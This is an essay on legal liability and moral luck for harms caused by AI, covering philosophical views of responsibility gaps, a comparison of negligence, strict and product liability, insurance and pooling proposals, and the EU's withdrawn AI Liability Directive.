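# Legal liability and moral luck in harms caused by AI

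## Moral luck, responsibility gaps and three liability rules

Legal liability is the duty to remedy a harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. Most of its rules belong to tort law, the part of private law that deals with injuries people do to one another. Two companies can build the same artificial intelligence (AI) system, test it equally well and sell it to similar customers, and a year later one faces a claim for millions of euros while the other has had no complaints. Neither company did anything that explains the difference. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a difference can affect how much blame someone deserves. Courts cannot wait for the answer, because a loss that nobody else pays for stays with the victim.

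### Moral luck and legal luck

The puzzle of moral luck starts from the idea that we may judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. If it is right, two people deserve the same moral judgment if they differ only by luck.

Ordinary judgments routinely break the principle. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, imagined a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and then runs over a child. The driver will blame himself for a death. Had no child run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, though his negligence would have been the same. In cases of moral luck like this one, a person's blame or praise appears to depend on things outside their control. Nagel found luck in people's characters, their circumstances,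 the prior causes of their actions and the results of those actions. The last kind, called resultant luck, is at stake when only one of two equally careless people causes harm.

Nagel thought that a driver who kills a child entirely without fault will feel awful but has nothing to reproach himself with, so he did not count the case as moral luck. But Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who coined the term "moral luck", observed that our sympathy for a faultless lorry driver presupposes "something special about his relation to the happening", which the absence of fault does not cancel (quoted by the legal scholar Voyiakis). Strict liability attaches a legal duty to that relation by making even careful people pay for harm they cause.

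Enoch (2008), in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, denies that moral luck exists and frames the issue as a comparison. Ann and Bill drive equally negligently, but a pedestrian happens to step in front of Bill's car only. We can compare their moral status without settling the hard question of how much control Bill had over the pedestrian's death, because it is enough that Ann and Bill controlled the same things. This approach suits AI well because it is unclear how far a developer controls what a trained model does. Two developers who trained the same model with the same care had the same control, however much that was.

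The counterpart in law is legal luck, which Herstein's *Legal Luck* defines as a person's legal status depending on facts outside their control. Nobody disputes that it exists. A court will order Bill to pay and will never hear of Ann, but people disagree about whether that is fair. Herstein also points out that legal luck comes in degrees. Courts normally limit liability to harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, which reduces the role of luck because someone who can foresee a harm can often make it less likely. Luck sometimes plays a larger role. For example, a person who injures a haemophiliac in a minor assault may owe damages for the whole injury, although nobody could have foreseen how bad it would be.

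The luck discussed so far is that of the person who causes harm. Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, calls this "liability luck" and contrasts it with the luck of victims. Where liability depends on fault, an injured pedestrian collects damages only if the driver who hit her happened to be careless. She can't control whether he is careless, just as he can't control whether she is crossing the road at that moment.

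### The responsibility gap

Ann and Bill are at least candidates for blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no candidate. A responsibility gap exists when an AI system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility for it. Matthias relied on two conditions. The person must have known the particular facts surrounding the action, and must have had control, which includes being free to choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

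He reasoned that the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict the machine's behavior and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is to blame.

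No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias traced how designers lost control through successive techniques. A programmer who writes code line by line can find and correct any faulty instruction. A neural network spreads information across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designer can only feed in test cases and observe the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error while it works, requires the designer to permit errors. An agent that moves by itself through a building or across the internet may go wrong where its maker can neither see nor intervene.

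In one of his examples, a self-adjusting lift strands an executive on the 34th floor. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and collides with a small child. In both cases, the manufacturer can say that the program was sound and that the behaviour came from experience the machine gathered after the sale. But opacity and continued learning are separate problems, because a system whose weights stay fixed after release no longer learns from use but is just as hard to interpret.

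The argument is weakest on what it counts as knowledge, because a maker may well know the odds of an error, and knowingly running a risk can be enough for responsibility. Matthias considered the odds in a footnote, supposing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He replied that a statistic does not guarantee against error and so does not help to assign responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure may come, drives anyway, loses control and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer at the time and did not know that the accident would happen that day, but is responsible for having knowingly run the risk. By the same reasoning, people who put a self-driving car on the road can be responsible for its accidents, because they know what kinds it can cause,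 if not when or where. On this view, lack of control does not create a responsibility gap by itself, though a gap can still open where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The chapter also distinguishes a true responsibility gap from confusion about who did what. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, several people were at fault, and it was hard to divide the blame among them. Many people are also involved in an AI system, so it can be just as hard to divide the blame for a harm even when there is no responsibility gap.

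A legislature can order someone to pay for harm without assuming that they knew or controlled anything. Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together and concluded that makers could justly bear neither, but his conclusion does not follow for legal responsibility. He himself noted that societies use taxation and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### What a claimant must prove

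Negligence, also called fault-based liability, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused her harm. A careless defendant who harms nobody is not liable, so liability depends partly on resultant luck. In the United States, according to an article in Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Developers of the most advanced AI systems therefore already face claims if they carelessly build, store or release a system that injures people or damages property.

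Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant, or someone the defendant answers for, caused the harm. Having taken every reasonable precaution is no defence. Employers are liable in this way when an employee negligently injures someone in the course of work.

Nagel suggested that in cases of negligence, ordinary blame corresponds to the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Negligence law works in roughly this way, except that it treats fault as all-or-nothing, so a small lapse and a gross one usually lead to the same damages if they cause the same harm. Strict liability depends on the outcome regardless of fault. Nagel wrote that, from the standpoint of the Control Principle, it "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position".

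Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and that one caused the other. In EU law she need not prove negligence, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. American lawyers also call product liability strict, but the label has become misleading because how strict the rule is depends largely on the type of defect.

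Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design" (quoted in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*). A bottle with a cracked neck is defective no matter how careful the bottler was. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available and that not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted this requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half of the states have now abandoned or restricted an older test based on the safety consumers expect.

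Proving that a manufacturer passed over a reasonable and safer design comes very close to proving that it was careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) accordingly describes "strict" product liability as having drifted towards negligence for design defects and inadequate warnings, while liability for manufacturing defects remains strict. This drift matters a great deal for AI because copies of a program rarely have manufacturing defects. Most complaints will therefore concern the design or the warnings, and an American claimant will have to satisfy something close to the negligence test. She might argue that a model behaving as nobody wanted has departed from its intended design and so has a manufacturing defect, but it is far from obvious that courts would agree.

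Proof is even harder when nobody can say why a system failed. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and hits another vehicle. The cause may be the code, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between subsystems. Under a fault-based rule, a victim who cannot prove that someone was at fault recovers nothing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence. The doctrine lets a claimant use the malfunction itself as evidence that something was wrong.

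### Developers A and B

Suppose that developers A and B release identical AI systems. Each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing €10 million of harm, so its expected harm is €10,000 a year. A precaution costing €4,000 a year would halve the risk, reducing expected harm by €5,000. Since the precaution saves more than it costs, assume that a court would consider it part of reasonable care. American courts have often reasoned this way since Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* One year, only A's system causes harm.

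If both developers skipped the precaution, then under negligence A pays €10 million, 2,500 times the price of the precaution, and B pays nothing for the same carelessness. To recover damages in negligence, A's victim must show that the carelessness caused her injury. If she can prove only that the precaution would have halved the risk, there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented her injury, just short of the usual standard of "more likely than not". She therefore needs evidence about how this particular accident happened. Under strict liability, she has to show only that A's system caused the injury. In a product liability claim, the missing precaution would be good evidence of a defect if A could have designed it into the system.

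Now suppose that both took the precaution and A's system caused harm anyway. Harm that occurs even though everyone has taken reasonable care is called residual harm. Under negligence, the victim bears the €10 million loss. Under strict liability, A bears it, despite having behaved exactly as B did. Under product liability, the result depends on whether the system was defective. An American claimant who challenges the design would have to show that A had passed over some further reasonable improvement. If A had shipped her a corrupted copy, she would win however careful A had been.

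| | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skipped the precaution | A pays €10 million | A pays €10 million | A pays if the omission made the system defective |
| Both took the precaution | The victim bears €10 million | A pays €10 million | A pays only if the system was defective anyway |

B pays nothing in any cell, so none of the three rules eliminates the injurer's luck. Negligence and strict liability also do not differ in the incentive they give, at least when courts apply them accurately. Under negligence, a developer who skips the precaution can expect to pay €10,000 a year, while one who takes it spends €4,000 and owes nothing further. Under strict liability, skipping the precaution still has an expected cost of €10,000, while taking it brings the total to €9,000, of which €4,000 is for the precaution and €5,000 is expected damages. Taking the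 precaution is cheaper under both rules. The choice between them determines who bears the remaining €5,000 a year, which falls on victims under negligence and on developers under strict liability.

All this assumes that A has €10 million. A small company may not, and then the victim bears the shortfall under every rule.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can supply the money, and it also reduces the effect of luck. If A and B both skipped the precaution and both carry full cover, each pays a premium of about €10,000 a year plus the insurer's costs, and the insurer pays for the accident. B, who was careless but lucky, therefore helps pay for the harm that A caused. Baker argues that insurance would remove the effect of luck completely only if the cover matched the liability and the premium depended on how riskily the policyholder behaves, regardless of whether an accident has happened. If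 the insurer raised only A's premium after the claim, some of the effect of luck would return.

American car insurance falls short on both counts, but it still spares drivers most of the financial consequences of bad luck. When Baker wrote, the compulsory minimum was typically $25,000 per injured person and $50,000 per accident, far less than a serious injury can cost. Yet in field research in Florida and Connecticut, he found that individual defendants almost never pay anything themselves. Insurers settle the great majority of claims by rules of thumb, typically without a formal admission of fault, and in many cases the driver may never learn whether anyone was paid. An unlucky driver is left with some worry and inconvenience and a somewhat higher premium. Baker notes that victims or their families sometimes insist that a driver pay personally, partly to punish them. These exceptions involve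 drunk drivers, people with substantial assets and too little cover, and, less often, ordinary drivers who have caused a death or a very severe injury.

Cars are easy to insure because there are millions of drivers, and their accidents are mostly small and unconnected. There are fewer AI developers, and the losses may be larger. If an insurer covered 1,000 developers in the position of A and B, each without the precaution, it should expect one €10 million claim a year on average. Even if the accidents were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of no claim in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. Identical systems may also share a flaw that causes many claims at once, which premiums set for one accident a year would not cover.

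Where insurance works, it relieves injurers far more than victims. A liability policy pays what the policyholder owes, and under negligence a careful driver owes nothing. A pedestrian hit by that driver gets nothing from the policy, however generous it is, and has to rely on health insurance, sick leave and family. Baker concluded that philosophers who want to contribute to policy on car accidents should focus on the luck of victims rather than the luck of drivers. Under a negligence rule, A's victim is in the same position as the pedestrian if developers A and B were both careful. Even full liability cover for both developers would pay none of her €10 million loss.

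Writers on AI disagree about how to shift losses away from victims when no one is at fault. Dickinson thinks private insurance that protects potential victims directly is the more efficient remedy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms. For those harms, a party that caused an accident despite taking care would owe damages, which its insurer would have to pay.

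## Philosophical arguments about luck and legal liability

### Fate and Fortune

Liability insurance can pay the damages a careless driver owes, but it does not settle whether he should owe them. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, set insurance aside and asked whether tort liability is fair in itself. He imagined two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each look away from the road for a moment to read about a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune finishes his journey without incident. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life. Hurt sues for $5 million, which is modest for such an injury but enough to bankrupt Fate.

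Fate owes far more than is proportionate to his fault, which was no greater than Fortune's. His fault was also very common. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) cites a 1970 study by the US Department of Transportation, which found that even "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., those without an accident in the past five years, made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving. If that is roughly right, carelessness does little to distinguish the drivers who end up in court from everyone else.

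This does not imply that Hurt should go uncompensated. He needs the money, but his need is no reason to take it from Fate rather than from Fortune or from all drivers. Waldron also examined the annulment theory, which defends tort law as a way to cancel wrongful gains and losses. But Fate gained nothing from the crash, and a payment from any source would cancel Hurt's loss.

If developers A and B both skipped the €4,000 precaution and only A's system caused €10 million of harm, A is in Fate's position and B is in Fortune's. The objection is weaker when the liable party is a company, though, because a company's owners normally lose no more than they invested, whereas Fate loses nearly everything he has.

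Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, defend tort law against Waldron and against Justice Holmes and Judge Posner, who inferred from its sensitivity to luck that it has nothing to do with wrongs. They argue that people can be responsible for a wrong without having controlled every relevant feature of the situation. They use "causal luck" for the luck that determines whether careless conduct injures anyone, and how badly, and regard it as a natural part of any law that lets people who have suffered a wrong seek redress. In Waldron's example of two careless drivers, Hurt can seek redress from Fate, who injured him, but nobody has an injury to redress from Fortune, who only endangered people.

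This explains well why A's victim may sue A and why nobody may sue B. It explains less well how much A must pay, unless redress has to mean full compensation for the loss, however minor the carelessness. It also gives the victim no claim when both developers took reasonable care, because nobody wronged her by the standard of negligence.

Goldberg and Zipursky also discuss compliance luck, which is luck in whether an honest effort to meet the legal standard succeeds. Some drivers are less skilled than average and fall short however hard they try. Similarly, A's engineers might search for a flaw as diligently as B's and miss it because they are less able. If a reasonable developer would have found the flaw, A is negligent. Goldberg and Zipursky think it is sensible for courts to use an external standard. Such a standard seems easier to accept for a developer than for a clumsy driver, since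 a developer can hire better engineers or delay the release.

Keating uses the argument from luck to defend strict liability. Nagel had accepted negligence but called strict liability irrational as a moral position. Keating replies that both rules hold people liable for harms that depend partly on luck and differ only in whether the conduct must be faulty, so luck is not a reason to prefer negligence. Keating adds that strict liability can even reduce the effect of luck if it charges the cost of accidents to large organised activities instead of to the individuals who happen to trigger them.

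Whether strict liability evens out luck depends on the size of the defendant. A company that runs 20,000 systems, each with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 2,000 after the precaution, should expect ten accidents a year, costing €100 million in total. If the accidents are independent, between seven and thirteen will occur in about 73% of years, so the company can budget for them. Developer A has only one system, so strict liability alone does nothing to even out its luck.

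### Sharing the cost among users

Small parties can pool their risks to get the protection that a large company gets from its size. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose such a pool for users of self-driving cars. They first consider requiring users to watch the road and intervene. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and a self-driving car would have to be safer than that to reach the market. Few people could stay alert for an emergency that comes once in 2 million kilometres. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a state defames users if it blames them for inattention when they could not have intervened in time.

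On this view, users can be held responsible for taking a known risk. They all take roughly the same risk, so they should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject charging the user whose car crashed, because that person did nothing different from the others and "was simply unlucky".

They also use the case to attack moral luck in general. Nagel held that luck affects blame only if the driver did something wrong. But every driver knowingly exposes other people to some danger, so perhaps no driver is entirely without fault. They argue that it would be absurd for luck to have no effect on a perfectly innocent driver's blame but a large effect on the blame of a driver who is only slightly at fault. Nagel can reply that if blame is the product of fault and outcome, as he suggested, it shrinks smoothly towards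 zero as the fault does. This reply does not undermine the argument for the pool, which needs only the premise that the users ran equal risks.

If the proposal were applied to developers, A, B and 998 others would each pay €5,000 a year, enough to cover the expected residual harm if all of them took the precaution. A's victim would receive her €10 million even though nobody was careless. The proposal's weakness is that a developer would gain by skipping the precaution. It would save €4,000 and add €5,000 to the pool's expected costs, but pay only €5 of that increase.

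Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin restrict their scheme to cars that users maintain, update and do not tamper with. They would limit manufacturers' liability to avoid deterring a technology that saves lives, but would keep it for cases like the Ford Pinto, which they say was sold in full knowledge of a major safety defect. A pool for developers would need similar exclusions, or contributions that rise with risk. Someone would still have to investigate who had been careless, but the victim would not have to wait for the result.

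The luck of victims gives a further reason for such a pool. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. They answer that the cars are still in everyone's interest if the cars raise nobody's risk in advance. That is a good reason to allow the cars, but it does not settle who should support the 4,000 families. In *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) question the fairness of tort law by distinguishing burdens that result from informed choice from those that result from fortune. A and B chose to release their systems, but A's victim may have made no such choice, so by this test hers is the clearest case of bad luck.

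### Four gaps and what damages can supply

A compensation pool or a strict liability rule can pay a victim without finding anyone to blame. Whether this fills a responsibility gap depends on the kind of gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term covers four different problems. The gap Matthias described is in culpability, or blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis she reached with an AI system. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor's software shaped them. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

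Damages help most with the problem of culpability. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame expresses the feelings of the people wronged, reinforces shared norms, discourages bad conduct and helps to compensate victims. Strict liability can compensate victims and discourage bad conduct without any finding of fault, but it cannot express deserved condemnation of a careful developer, because a careful developer does not deserve condemnation.

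A negligence trial can force a developer to give evidence about what it tested and why it released the system. Under strict liability the claimant has to prove only causation, so the developer may never have to explain its choices. Victims can therefore win most easily under strict liability, but they may also learn the least about why the harm happened. Baker's research on car accidents suggests that settlement can also leave victims without an explanation, whichever rule applies.

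Damages are a poor remedy for the public accountability gap because a citizen who cannot find out why an agency refused her application may have suffered no injury that tort law recognises. Damages do more for active responsibility, since the prospect of paying €10 million gives a company a reason to take precautions. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want engineers to see protecting other people as part of their job, and a company can set money aside for claims without its engineers ever thinking about the people who might bring them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" when proposals revise liability rules but neglect the moral and social practices that would also have to change.

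### Moral entanglement

Some writers have compared autonomous systems to livestock, whose owners may be strictly liable when the animals wander onto a neighbour's land. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that such a rule may be good policy but thinks that it "solves the wrong problem", because a finding of strict liability does not establish whether the person who pays is to blame. Strict liability also has no counterpart for praise, so it does not settle whether developers deserve credit when their systems do good. And it varies between jurisdictions, some of which may have unjust laws. These points are correct, but they count only against people who offer liability as an answer to the moral question, which a legislature that wants victims compensated need not do.

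Goetze's own answer starts from ordinary cases in which people take responsibility for what someone else did. A child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents are not to blame, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement, which holds where it is unclear how far a person's own agency extends into the behaviour of someone or something else.

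Developers are entangled with their systems in this way, even when the systems learn, because they choose the training data, write the reward function and judge when training is complete. So when a system causes harm, they ought to apologise, offer compensation where they can, explain what happened and correct the system, although they may not be to blame.

Entanglement leaves the asymmetry between A and B in place, since only A has a victim to apologise to. It may still give B something to do, because B has an identical system and strong reason to check it for any flaw that A's accident reveals.

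Less attractively, Goetze makes the strength of an entanglement depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who cares deeply about her profession would then owe more than a colleague who did the same work but thinks of it as just a job, which seems the wrong way round. Entanglement also doesn't specify how much a developer owes or by when, and it provides no way to make a reluctant developer pay.

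### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, proposes a moral counterpart of strict liability that does not depend on identity. People are "strictly morally answerable" for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, because he killed the child and drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents. The child's parents may therefore demand an answer from him. The answer can be short, for example that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control.

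Kiener builds his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that when we fail to do what a reason requires, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver had reason to avoid hitting the child. He can no longer do that, but he can still avoid adding disrespect to the harm, as he would by dismissing the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

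Kiener's rule differs from strict liability in the effect of evidence of care. Under his rule, a developer that proves it took every precaution must still answer for the harm, but the evidence clears it of blame.

With AI, the rule makes many people answerable for the same harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car accelerates and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both Carol and Dan must answer for it. In a more realistic case, testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed to the harm must answer for it too. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather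 than a gap.

The dispute is about what answerability requires. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the lorry driver's accident reflects nothing about his judgment. Voyiakis suggests, more modestly, that we may want the driver to speak simply because we need to find out what happened, and a driver who brushes the matter aside makes that harder. If so, the demand that he speak should lapse once everyone knows he was faultless. Kiener thinks the driver would still owe an acknowledgement, and many bereaved parents would probably agree.

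Even if Kiener is right, his account does more to fill the moral accountability gap than to help victims get compensation. A victim who can demand answers from six groups of people may get an explanation from each and still receive no money. Liability law has to specify a defendant, which it can do without settling who else owes her an answer.

### Taking responsibility

Kiener (2022) argued in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI simply by saying so, before or after it happens, much as they give permission by consenting. He rejected a stronger proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a military commander must accept in advance that they are liable to blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

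Enoch, who also influenced Goetze, describes taking responsibility as a moral power that people can, and sometimes should, use over the unintended consequences of their actions. He thinks tort law can help by holding a driver or developer to their decision to take responsibility, so that the victim need not fear they will change their mind. In his view, a legal system that made this difficult would be worse in that respect. His example is New Zealand, where a public insurance scheme largely replaces individual tort liability for personal injury. He thinks such a scheme might make up for this loss by giving people a formal way to apologise.

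Voyiakis doubts that the law is suited to the task. Even on Enoch's account, people should take responsibility for blameless accidents only occasionally, and the law is good at giving people powers but bad at stopping people from overusing them. Once some people routinely accept responsibility, others may be criticised for declining. An offer to take responsibility can also end an inquiry too soon. If A apologises and pays at once, everyone involved may be content to stop investigating before anyone learns why the system failed, and B's customers will remain exposed to the same flaw.

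His deeper doubt is whether we need the practice at all. Airbags and automatic brakes have made some driving skills less necessary, and few people regret this. Similarly, good public insurance may make it less necessary for individuals to bear the cost of accidents that were not their fault. Taking responsibility would then be admirable but optional. This argument seems right about money, but it is less convincing about apology and explanation, which an insurance fund cannot give on a developer's behalf.

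Taking responsibility also differs from having a court impose it. If A pays only because a judgment orders it to, A has not exercised a moral power, and its victim receives only compensation.

### Whether the gap is a problem

All these proposals assume that a responsibility gap would be worth filling. Huzeyfe Demirtas denies this in *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic*. His claim that the gap is not new has wide support. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that philosophers have discussed possible gaps in the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash, where the responsibility of the individuals involved seemed to fall short of the harm. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI gap reduces to older problems about collective agency and about harms to which many people contribute.

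The claim that responsibility gaps are inevitable is more radical. In *Responsibility for Consequences and the AI Responsibility Gap with Huzeyfe Demirtas*, an episode of their philosophy podcast, Cyr and Flummer link it to another of Demirtas's papers, in which he bids "farewell to responsibility for consequences". He rejects a popular compromise about moral luck, which holds that a careless driver who kills a child is no more to blame than one who gets home safely, but is to blame for more things, including the death. If people are never morally responsible for the consequences of what they do, then every harm falls into a responsibility gap, whether or not AI caused it.

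Such a gap need not be troubling, because people remain responsible for the risks they choose to take. If A and B both skipped the precaution, we can blame them equally for that. If neither skipped it, there may be nobody to blame, and it would be a mistake to look for someone. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise concludes that a gap is not necessarily problematic.

Others would still fill the responsibility gap. Gong (2025) proposes holding people responsible if they voluntarily gave up control over a situation and expected to benefit from doing so, and argues that every apparent gap involves at least one such person. A developer that releases a learning system for profit fits this description well. But A and B both fit it, so the proposal would have to explain why only A should answer for an injury. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace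 much of the disagreement to an old question about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. A victim with no proper target for her resentment has lost something if those reactions are central to responsibility, and much less if they are not.

Demirtas's argument also does not affect the other gaps. For example, a doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis owes her patient an explanation whether or not anyone is to blame for the result.

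If Demirtas is right, liability no longer has to serve as a substitute for blame, but someone still has to bear the €10 million cost. A and B are equally responsible morally when they take equal care, so their moral responsibility cannot explain why A should pay and B should not. The reason might instead be that the victim has a claim for redress against whoever wronged her, or that the prospect of paying makes developers careful. Negligence law can provide that redress and encourage care, yet still leave the victim of a careful developer without compensation. To justify compensating her, a legislature needs a different argument, one about who should bear the cost of a risky activity when nobody has done anything wrong.

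## European liability law for AI

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability for AI. A directive requires EU member states to change their own laws. The AI Liability Directive, which never became law, would have made claims easier to prove while keeping fault as the condition for compensation. The Product Liability Directive, which did become law, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, whether or not they were careless.

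### Help with proof

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) covered claims under national fault-based rules. The Commission thought victims might find it excessively difficult to prove fault and causation when a careless act leads to injury through an opaque AI system. It proposed two measures to make proof easier and left each country to define fault.

Article 3 would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category defined in the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI. An injured person could have applied for an order before suing if the company had refused her own request and she could show that her claim was plausible. Courts could have ordered only necessary and proportionate disclosure, taking trade secrets into account. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that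 the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant disproved it.

Article 4 concerned causation. An AI case has two causal links, one from the defendant's fault to the system's output and one from the output to the harm. Courts would have presumed the link between fault and output under three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it after a failure to disclose. The fault had to be a breach of a legal duty directly intended to prevent the harm that occurred.
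2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output caused her harm.

Suppose an operator has a duty to keep a delivery robot inside a car park, and the robot hits a cyclist on the road outside. The breach probably influenced where the robot went, so the presumption would apply and the cyclist would not have to explain the robot's software. She would still have to prove that the robot injured her. If the operator had only failed to register the robot with an authority, the presumption would not apply, because that failure is unlikely to have affected the robot's behaviour.

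This presumption would have helped developer A's victim if A had skipped the €4,000 precaution. She can show only a 50% chance that the precaution would have prevented her injury, and national laws in the EU often require a high degree of probability. A 50% chance would probably count as "reasonably likely", and A would then have had to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the harm. But if A's system was high-risk, skipping the precaution would have counted only if it breached certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and robustness.

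If A took the precaution, the first condition is not met. Disclosure would only confirm that A had been careful, and the victim would bear the €10 million loss unless national law gave her a claim that did not require proof of fault. The directive would have let countries keep such rules but would not have required them.

The Commission had also considered combining the aids to proof with strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and citizens who answered its consultation strongly supported strict liability with insurance, while most business respondents thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose to start with the aids to proof alone, arguing that AI products capable of endangering the public at large were not yet widely available. National laws would have been due two years after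 the directive took effect, and under Article 5 the Commission would have reconsidered strict liability and insurance five years after that. People harmed by AI whose developers had been careful would therefore have waited at least seven years for a decision on whether to help them.

### The withdrawal and the dispute over revival

The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the AI liability proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, the Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or a different approach.

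Other explanations for the withdrawal soon circulated. The announcement came just after a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone accepts that American opposition may have played a part but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Stanciuc links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

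The official reason for the withdrawal was a forecast that lawmakers would not agree, made before Parliament had voted. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, records a plan for a plenary vote in February 2026 and Polish interest in continuing the talks among governments, but it also shows that those talks were still preliminary more than two years after the proposal. In May 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that in December the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court. Disagreement therefore seems enough to explain the withdrawal, whatever influence Washington had.

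The proposal did not cover harm that a person caused after taking advice from an AI system, as when a doctor follows a mistaken recommendation. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace such harm to a human decision in the ordinary way. Frattone objects that people often rely heavily on the system's advice without checking it properly.

*Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, calls the result of the directive's withdrawal "legal roulette". The metaphor has some basis, because the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs the claim, and a victim rarely chooses where an accident happens. But the directive would have removed only part of this luck, because it left the definition of fault, the standard of proof and the calculation of damages to national law.

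On 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in the European Parliament over the withdrawal of the directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reversed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer pays. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

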